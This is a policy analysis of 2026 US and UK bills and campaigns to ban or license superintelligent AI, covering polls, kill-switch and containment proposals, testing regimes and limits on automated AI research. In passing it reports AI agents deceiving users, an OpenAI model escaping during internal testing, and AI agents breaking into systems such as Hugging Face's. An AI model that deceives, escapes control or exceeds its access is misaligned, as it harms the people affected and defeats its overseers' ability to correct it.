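On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines an AI system as superintelligent if its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a wide range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. The bill would bar any person or company from developing or deploying either kind.

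The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department was running and had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would therefore license the advanced AI that it does not ban. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

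Another clause bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

People who violated the bans or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

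Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products even more advanced. Casar said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

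### What the Data for Progress poll measured

On September 9, two weeks before the unveiling, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported the proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligent programs, while 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent among Republicans.

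That nine-point gap between the parties is small for a proposal by two of the most left-wing members of Congress. It would probably widen in a real campaign, because opponents would tell Republican voters who sponsored the bill. In the 2024 polling on SB 1047, the supporters' lead shrank after respondents saw who supported and opposed it.

The respondents were reacting to a short description, since the sponsors had announced the plan but not yet released the bill. Common Dreams described the forbidden programs as ones that could surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. The definition in the sponsors' summary is much broader and covers an AI that only equals people at many tasks, even if it shuts down whenever its operator tells it to. A voter might well object to an AI that surpasses people and resists shutdown, but not to one that does a competent accountant's work.

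The supporters may also disagree about whether a ban should apply "permanently." In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, more than half of the people who were "not bought in" to superhuman AI would have allowed it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The Data for Progress result is good evidence that most voters want advanced AI paused and superintelligence stopped for now, but weak evidence that they want this definition or a ban with no conditions for lifting it.

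Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the summary does not say that public buy-in could help end the ban. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a later Congress would have to repeal the ban. Repeal would also be a form of public consent, and a more definite one than buy-in because it requires a recorded vote.

### Whether present models would be illegal

The definition, read literally, may already cover the leading models. A court's answer would depend largely on which human it used for comparison. Current systems translate, write software, summarize contracts and answer medical questions at least as well as an average adult, and most people would call that a broad range of tasks. The Associated Press describes current frontier models as "independently and expertly solving complex, multistep problems". A lab's lawyers would reply that human cognitive performance means everything a mind can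 do, and would list the tasks their model still fails.

Roll Call notes that "superintelligence" usually refers to AI that surpasses people, while artificial general intelligence would only equal them. The sponsors extended the ban to general intelligence by including AI that "matches" human performance. OpenAI's mission statement commits the company to building general intelligence, so the bill would outlaw its stated purpose.

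The precursor clause seems even more likely to cover existing products. Common Dreams mentions reports of AI agents deceiving users, and the Associated Press says that frontier models are writing their own internal code. If prosecutors read "deceive humans" and "modify its own functions" literally, they could target systems that millions of people use at work. Casar evidently does not intend this, since he said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

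The vagueness could also invalidate the criminal penalties, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of the Armed Career Criminal Act because judges had never agreed on which crimes carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. A researcher facing 20 years in prison could argue that a "broad range" of tasks is also too vague.

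There is still a good reason to define superintelligence broadly. Labs discover much of what a model can do only after training it. If a ban covered only systems far beyond the best humans, officials might have nothing to enforce until such a system existed, and by then they might be unable to enforce the ban. Listing precursors is therefore sensible, but the list needs measurable thresholds, such as how much a model improves a novice's chances of making a pathogen. Congress could tell the new department to set those thresholds.

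### The length of the pause and the international clause

The pause would last as long as it took to set up the department and write its rules, and the sponsors' summary gives no deadline for either. Experience with other agencies suggests this could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013, because Republican senators objected to the agency's structure. With AI development on hold, opponents of regulation would have a strong incentive to get the department running quickly, while advocates of a permanent halt would have an incentive to delay it. A president who disliked the pause could end it by approving weak rules.

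The bill would make it US policy to seek agreements that ban superintelligence everywhere, backed by export controls. The domestic pause would not wait for those agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, object to this. Sanders and Casar presented the bill during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, a day after President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits.

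The history of biological weapons offers some support to each side. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally gave up the American biological weapons program, and within three years the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning these weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own program. Unilateral restraint may therefore make an agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't make the other country comply. A treaty on AI would need inspections, which the biological weapons treaty lacked.

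### Earlier bills on testing and shutdown

Members of Congress had been working on less drastic bills for a year before Sanders and Casar proposed their ban. In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy. The program's stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data" it needs for oversight. Developers could not deploy a covered system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day, according to the security company ObjectSecurity. That minimum would have been about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

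Hawley and Blumenthal's program would prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", but their bill does not decide whether anyone may build it. The energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Hawley also joined Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in introducing the AI LEAD Act that September. It would classify AI systems as products and make their developers and deployers liable for harm, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

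The next serious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and be audited every six months by licensed private organizations. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* calls it a "visibility" bill rather than a "control" bill, because it would have let officials see what the labs were doing but not forbid much of it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework proposed so far but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

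Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that they turned a discussion draft into legislation in only seven weeks. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Republican sponsors emphasized its narrow scope. Scott Franklin of Florida said it focused "only on the handful of companies" with the most advanced models, quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

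On the same day, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This closely matches the result of a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, in which 86 percent of respondents agreed that the most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch. But a switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI linked its models to the breach only after Hugging Face had contained it.

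The breach also changed what some members wanted from the FRONTIER Act. One of its sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI systems and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan and Don Beyer, another Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in pressing House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Congress left to campaign without passing the bill.

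### The bills of December 2026

Trahan released her revised FRONTIER Act in November. Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI (SAFE AI) Act on November 19 and released a discussion draft on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

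| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Control over release | Commerce secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Developer needs approval before release | Government can block dangerous models |
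| Direct limits on automated AI research | Regulator may impose them | None | None |

### Who would test the models

The case for private testers is that AI changes faster than the government can write rules or hire people. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy group Fathom, supported the July version of the FRONTIER Act for this reason. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he argued for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" whom the government could hold accountable for real-world outcomes. Private firms can also pay salaries closer to what the labs pay, which matters because few people know how to test these systems.

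Competition among verifiers could also make them lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. If labs can choose their verifiers, a verifier known for failing models may run out of clients. Congress could avoid this by having the regulator assign verifiers to labs and set the fees.

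Government evaluators would not depend on the labs for business. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The SAFE AI Act would put federal employees in that role. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly stationed full-time inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. These inspectors see problems that a scheduled visit would miss, but they may start to share the outlook of the people they work beside for years.

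The small number of frontier labs also favors government testing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's policy blueprint, argues that with roughly five such labs, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a private industry created from scratch. Testing five labs' models might require a few hundred good evaluators, a small number by federal standards. However, the institute warns that testing requirements will have force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

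### Who could stop a release

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime for releases. American drug regulation shows why it matters whether a company needs approval or can proceed unless officials object. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration did not object within a set time. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, Congress required the agency's approval before any new drug could be sold. If an agency has too few staff, dangerous products may reach the public when it must object to stop them, but requiring its approval delays safe products as well as dangerous ones.

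OpenAI once openly advocated licensing frontier models, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but by 2025 Sam Altman had turned against required approval. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. That wording would fit any of the three December bills, including the one closest to the required approval Altman opposed in 2025.

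Licensing would also give the president leverage over the labs. In 1973, while the Washington Post was reporting on Watergate, allies of President Nixon challenged the licenses of two Florida television stations owned by the newspaper's parent company. A future administration could similarly delay a model from a lab that had criticized it. But the Trump administration has already held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI with few published rules, and Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as in effect formalizing that approach. A law with stated criteria and a right of appeal could protect the labs better than the present arrangement.

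Anthropic circulated a draft bill of its own, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. After safety advocates reacted angrily, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

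The threshold in Anthropic's draft uses the same figures as California's definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. California uses them to decide which risks a company must write about, while the draft would use them to limit what the government may stop. Officials might have trouble proving that an untried model could cause that much harm.

### Liability and automated AI research

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a company in Hugging Face's position would generally have to show that OpenAI was careless. The draft seems closer to the strict liability that the law professor Paul Ohm recommended at Hawley's hearing. It would give labs a reason to prevent accidents that no regulator had thought to test for. Insurers might also start inspecting labs before covering them. Deciding what counts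 as unintended would be hard. If a customer tells an agent to get some data by any means and it breaks into a server, the lab and the customer could each blame the other.

The draft's most unusual clauses concern automated AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit the resources that go into developing frontier models, or maintain specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. An earlier proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have directed CAISI to track the practice. Its sponsors wrote it in direct response to the lab employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

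These clauses could turn several of the labs' own ideas into law. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, proposed a cap on computing power for AI research, which would be a limit on inputs. Altman and Brockman proposed capability thresholds, which would limit growth. CAISI could enforce the cap more easily, because computing power can be metered, whereas a company could dispute almost any measure of capability. However, the draft would allow CAISI to set limits without requiring it to, so an administration that opposed slowing AI down could choose not to set any.

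The SAFE AI evaluators would also test models before a company used them internally. This is an advantage over a license that covers only release, under which a lab could use an unlicensed model in-house to help train its successor.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's former target date for having a true automated AI researcher. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models. But if the embedded evaluators start late, the secretary would have to rely mostly on what the labs chose to report. Some delay is unavoidable because a new agency needs time to hire people and write rules, but Congress could shorten it by starting with inspections at the few largest labs.

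### Which bill fits the polls

When the AI Policy Institute gave people the options of mandatory safety standards and a ban, most preferred the standards. On this evidence, the three December bills are closer to what most people want than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is.

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act best matches public opinion. It sets binding standards, which most of the institute's respondents wanted and the FRONTIER Act lacks. Its limits on capability growth could satisfy the majority who think AI is developing too quickly, and its rules on human oversight address the widespread demand that government keep AI under human control. Transformer, where Hashim and colleagues publish, also reports a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

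The MONITOR Act's central idea has the most direct polling. Monmouth University and Rethink Priorities both found in 2023 that majorities supported regulating AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. Those results are more than three years old, and some respondents may have been thinking of warning labels instead of approval before sale. But people know roughly what the agency does, which makes the question easier to answer than one about verification organizations.

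The polls provide less evidence about who should do the testing. Sargent and colleagues asked who should manage and operate the most capable AI systems, not who should inspect them, so their results don't favor either model of testing. Fox News found a lack of faith in federal regulation, which is a problem for all three bills, especially the one that relies on federal evaluators.

Several provisions go well beyond what these polls covered. Common Dreams' account of the Data for Progress question mentions the pause and the prohibition, but not prison terms, forced dissolution of companies or the destruction of existing systems. A poll on the SAFE AI Act would need to ask about the 18-month delay, the limits on research inputs and liability for unintended actions. The closest evidence on liability is AIPI's 2024 polling in California, where most respondents preferred enforcing standards before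 any harm to holding companies liable afterward, while the SAFE AI Act would do both. A good poll would describe each provision with its likely downsides, such as delayed cures or a lost lead over China, and randomly vary the wording.

### How sponsors use public opinion

The sponsors mention public concern less often than one would expect from the polls. In the press release on the outline, Jacobs said that Americans are "rightly concerned about unchecked AI", while Beyer cited recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Maloy said that companies should show "they've done their homework" before releasing their most powerful systems widely, and stressed that Utah could keep its own safeguards. In his September essay, Schiff said that the message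 from AI experts and industry executives was clear and wrote, "We must heed their call".

This fits Kingdon's account of how a crisis opens the way for a proposal. The members who appeal to voters most openly are thinking about the next election. In separate opinion pieces on the 2028 presidential race, Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver the guardrails voters are asking for, and Moran told Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

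### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills is close to passing. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed will expire, so the sponsors will have to introduce them again. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft, and its sponsors are seeking advice on it from experts and the relevant committees. They probably published it in December mainly to have a text ready when the new committee chairs start planning hearings.

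Maloy is the only Republican among the lead sponsors of the three December bills. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors and would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Even with his support, she would need many more Republicans to get past a Senate filibuster.

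## The UK Parliament campaign on superintelligence

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could bind at least one frontier lab. Such a law should also be easier to pass than a US federal one, because a British prime minister normally has a majority in the House of Commons, no president can veto a bill, and the unelected House of Lords can delay most bills but not block them.

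In 2024 the Labour Party won a Commons majority with a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. It has still not introduced the bill, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI has spent two years urging Parliament to hold ministers to the promise, and more recently has also urged it to ban superintelligence.

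### How ControlAI recruits members

ControlAI asks members of Parliament individually, mostly without an introduction, for a meeting about the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. It began doing this in November 2024 and, by its own count, has since briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the prime minister's office.

Members who agree can sign a short public statement and have their name and photograph put on the group's website. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* warns that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised. This wording makes it easy for Labour members to sign, because they are only asking for what their party's manifesto offered.

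ControlAI also encourages the public to write to lawmakers, and it partly credits "thousands of messages" from supporters for the signatures. But about half of the signers at Westminster sit in the Lords, whose members have no constituents and don't face election.

By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names the former defense secretary Des Browne and the former environment minister Zac Goldsmith among the campaign's leaders. By early May 2026 there were 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 46 of them were MPs, or 7 percent of the 650 in the Commons. In July, Fortune (2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the campaign.

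More than 100 signatures from roughly 150 briefings is a high rate for a small group. The briefings are probably less persuasive than this suggests, because a member who agrees to discuss human extinction with strangers is more likely than most to share their concern. Signing also requires very little of a member.

### What the British public told pollsters

ControlAI commissioned polls to show parliamentarians that voters agreed with it. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the group, and Time reported the results the next month. Eighty-seven percent would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. Sixty-three percent favored banning AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful, and 60 percent favored banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Only 9 percent trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when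 discussing regulation.

The question about proving safety invites agreement, like the American question about an off switch. None of the results that Time reported show whether people would still support a law if it had a drawback, such as losing access to the newest American models, which ministers now emphasize.

Two independent research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 people across the UK in late 2024. Seventy-two percent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. Eighty-eight percent thought it was important for government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

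This survey supports ControlAI's claim that the public wants binding rules. It does not test whether the public wants a ban, because most of its questions were about existing uses of AI, such as facial recognition in policing and cancer detection. The 60 percent figure therefore rests on a campaign group's question. British respondents might, like Americans, prefer mandatory standards to a ban if a pollster offered both.

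### What reached the parliamentary record

Members have several ways to raise a subject the government would rather leave alone, but most of them oblige ministers only to reply.

| Procedure | Use in this campaign | What it requires of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Westminster Hall debate (Commons) | December 10, 2025 | A minister's reply; no vote |
| Question for short debate (Lords) | January 8, January 29 and June 4, 2026 | A minister's reply; no vote |
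| Committee report | September 14 and November 18, 2026 | A written response, normally within two months |
| Ten Minute Rule bill | September 8, 2026 | Nothing |
| Amendment to a government bill | Proposed shutdown power for data centers | Accepting it, or defeating it if its sponsor forces a vote |

The independent MP Iqbal Mohamed opened the December debate on AI safety in a side chamber where members cannot vote (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A month later Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, led a debate in the Lords and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognize superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

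Other speakers that day pressed the government on its unkept promise. Lord Colgrain, another Conservative, complained that businesses had to prepare for heavy regulation without knowing whether it would come. Baroness Cass quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who expected that "a larger swath of society is going to want to make decisions" about AI systems and thought leaving those decisions to companies would be a failure.

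On January 29 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence. The ten members who spoke before the minister were about evenly divided, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, cited a call for a ban with the same conditions as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, including public buy-in.

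The objections were mostly practical. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would probably obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He suggested a legal duty on companies to open their models to the institute for testing.

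Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that if Western countries stopped developing superintelligence, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first, since it would be easier to hide than a nuclear program. That comparison seems weak while frontier training depends on huge data centers and on chips that few companies can make. Zac Goldsmith had told the Lords three weeks earlier that this supply chain offered points of control. The possibility that China might build superintelligence first is a much more serious concern.

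Two committees then asked for legislation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) mainly addresses discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, so it adds more to the case for regulating AI in general than to the case against superintelligence.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee addressed ControlAI's concerns more directly. On October 13 it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

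*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in British oversight. These include no legal right to examine models, no duty to report incidents, no control over models that labs use internally, and no power to stop a release. The committee wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". This is a clear statement of the principle that the public consents through its representatives, from a committee on which Labour MPs hold seven of the eleven seats.

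### The superintelligence bill

ControlAI had also drafted a bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee, introduced a bill in the Commons on September 8, 2026. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* confirms that ControlAI wrote it. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, it is meant to prevent such development within the UK and would also create monitoring and control powers.

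Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The lawmakers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

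Fewer parliamentarians signed this letter than the earlier statement. Timing may explain some of the gap, and the statement's total includes members of the devolved legislatures. But the letter called for a ban while the statement called for regulation, so the statement's 125 signatures shouldn't count as endorsements of a ban.

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher (an MP who isn't a minister or an opposition spokesperson) make a short speech proposing a new law. The Commons set the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday, November 13. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and usually leaves 13 Fridays a session for bills like this one. If time runs out before MPs reach a bill, a single member can block it by calling out "object". MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills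 have little chance of becoming law without government support, so members often propose them to raise awareness. An earlier AI bill by Lord Holmes of Richmond got only a first reading, a formality without debate, in the Lords in March 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025).

Sobel's other proposal was an amendment to a bill with a better chance of passing, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers intend to pass. The amendment, backed by Sobel and more than ten other MPs, would let a minister order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* gives its definition of superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This definition depends on what a system could do to a country, whereas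 the one in the Sanders and Casar bill compares AI with human ability. That makes ControlAI's definition narrower, but officials might be unable to show that a system meets it until an emergency has begun.

### Why the promised AI bill keeps slipping

The government's explanations for the missing bill have changed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. That month Britain declined to sign a declaration supported by 60 countries at an international AI summit in Paris. By June the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, delaying any law by at least another year. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel blamed "competing priorities".

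Ministers also worried about economic growth. American companies announced £31 billion of technology investment in Britain during Trump's state visit in September 2025, so the government had more investment to lose. In February 2026 Lord Leong told peers that the government would legislate "where necessary" but "without stifling innovation", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

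The government was still undecided on AI regulation after the break-ins by AI agents that summer. In a September letter to the business committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. By December it wanted an international agreement before a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

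The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the bluntest answer on December 6, when he said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He argued that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law, that no country could pass such a law on its own, and that independent testing before release should not be a legal duty (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*).

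AI labs could plausibly withhold models from Britain if Parliament regulates them. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its models from the European Union, citing uncertainty about the rules there, and Britain is a smaller market. But the risk depends heavily on what the law requires. Labs did not leave California over SB 53, and they would have little reason to leave Britain over similar disclosure duties. A power to hold back a release is more likely to cause delays. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

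Reynolds's argument about a ban is stronger. The UK could forbid Google DeepMind from building superintelligence in London, but Google could move the work to California.

### The case for existing regulators and the AI Security Institute

Baroness Lloyd of Effra made the government's fullest case in reply to Lord Hunt. She argued that regulators who already know medicine, finance or broadcasting are best placed to judge AI in their own fields, so Britain regulates most AI where people use it. The AI Security Institute studies the models themselves, and by January 2026 it had tested more than 30 in close cooperation with the labs. Companies had used its findings to strengthen their safeguards. She also argued that Britain would be safest if it was competitive in AI, because it matters who builds and influences the technology.

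The institute is the strongest part of this case. It has some of the world's best evaluators, and labs give them access even though no law requires it. Constantin reports that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. If the labs responded to a law by cooperating only as far as it required, Britain might learn less than it does now.

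But a lab can withdraw voluntary access at any time, including when the institute is about to find something that would embarrass the lab. The institute also can't stop a release, even if its test results are alarming. Regulating AI by its use does not help much with a model that escapes during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in July, because no customer in medicine or finance is using it yet. Existing regulators may be able to handle a faulty diagnostic tool, but not the risks that led Labour to promise a law.

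### What a backbench campaign can win

ControlAI's campaign has put superintelligence on the parliamentary record, given members a text to support and made ministers explain themselves. It has not changed the law. A government with a majority can ignore 46 MPs more easily than Republican leaders in the US Senate could ignore four of their own members in 2025. But voters know whom to hold responsible, because ministers can't blame a filibuster or a veto.

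The government has moved toward some of the campaign's requests. On November 30 Burnham promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must keep control of AI. He told MPs that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). ControlAI's influence is hard to isolate. The September letter had asked him to use the G20, but he had also just heard warnings from the AI Security Institute and dealt with a cyberattack on the department that pays benefits. His four proposed guardrails cover control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. They do not include a ban or address whether the public wants superintelligence built.

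Ministers may also be acquiring legal powers without a separate AI bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the government proposed its own addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This is compatible with Reynolds's position, because ministers could choose when to order a test instead of being required by law to test every model. It would still give Britain a legal basis for some of what the institute now does by invitation.

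Lord Hunt's favorite precedent, the regulation of research on human embryos, shows how backbench pressure can lead to a different law from the one backbenchers sought. In 1984 a government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed letting scientists study embryos for up to 14 days under license. The following year MPs voted 238 to 66 for a backbench bill by Enoch Powell that would have banned nearly all such research, but it failed because its opponents used up the available time. In 1990 the government introduced its own bill and gave MPs a free vote, and they chose Warnock's licensing system over a ban.
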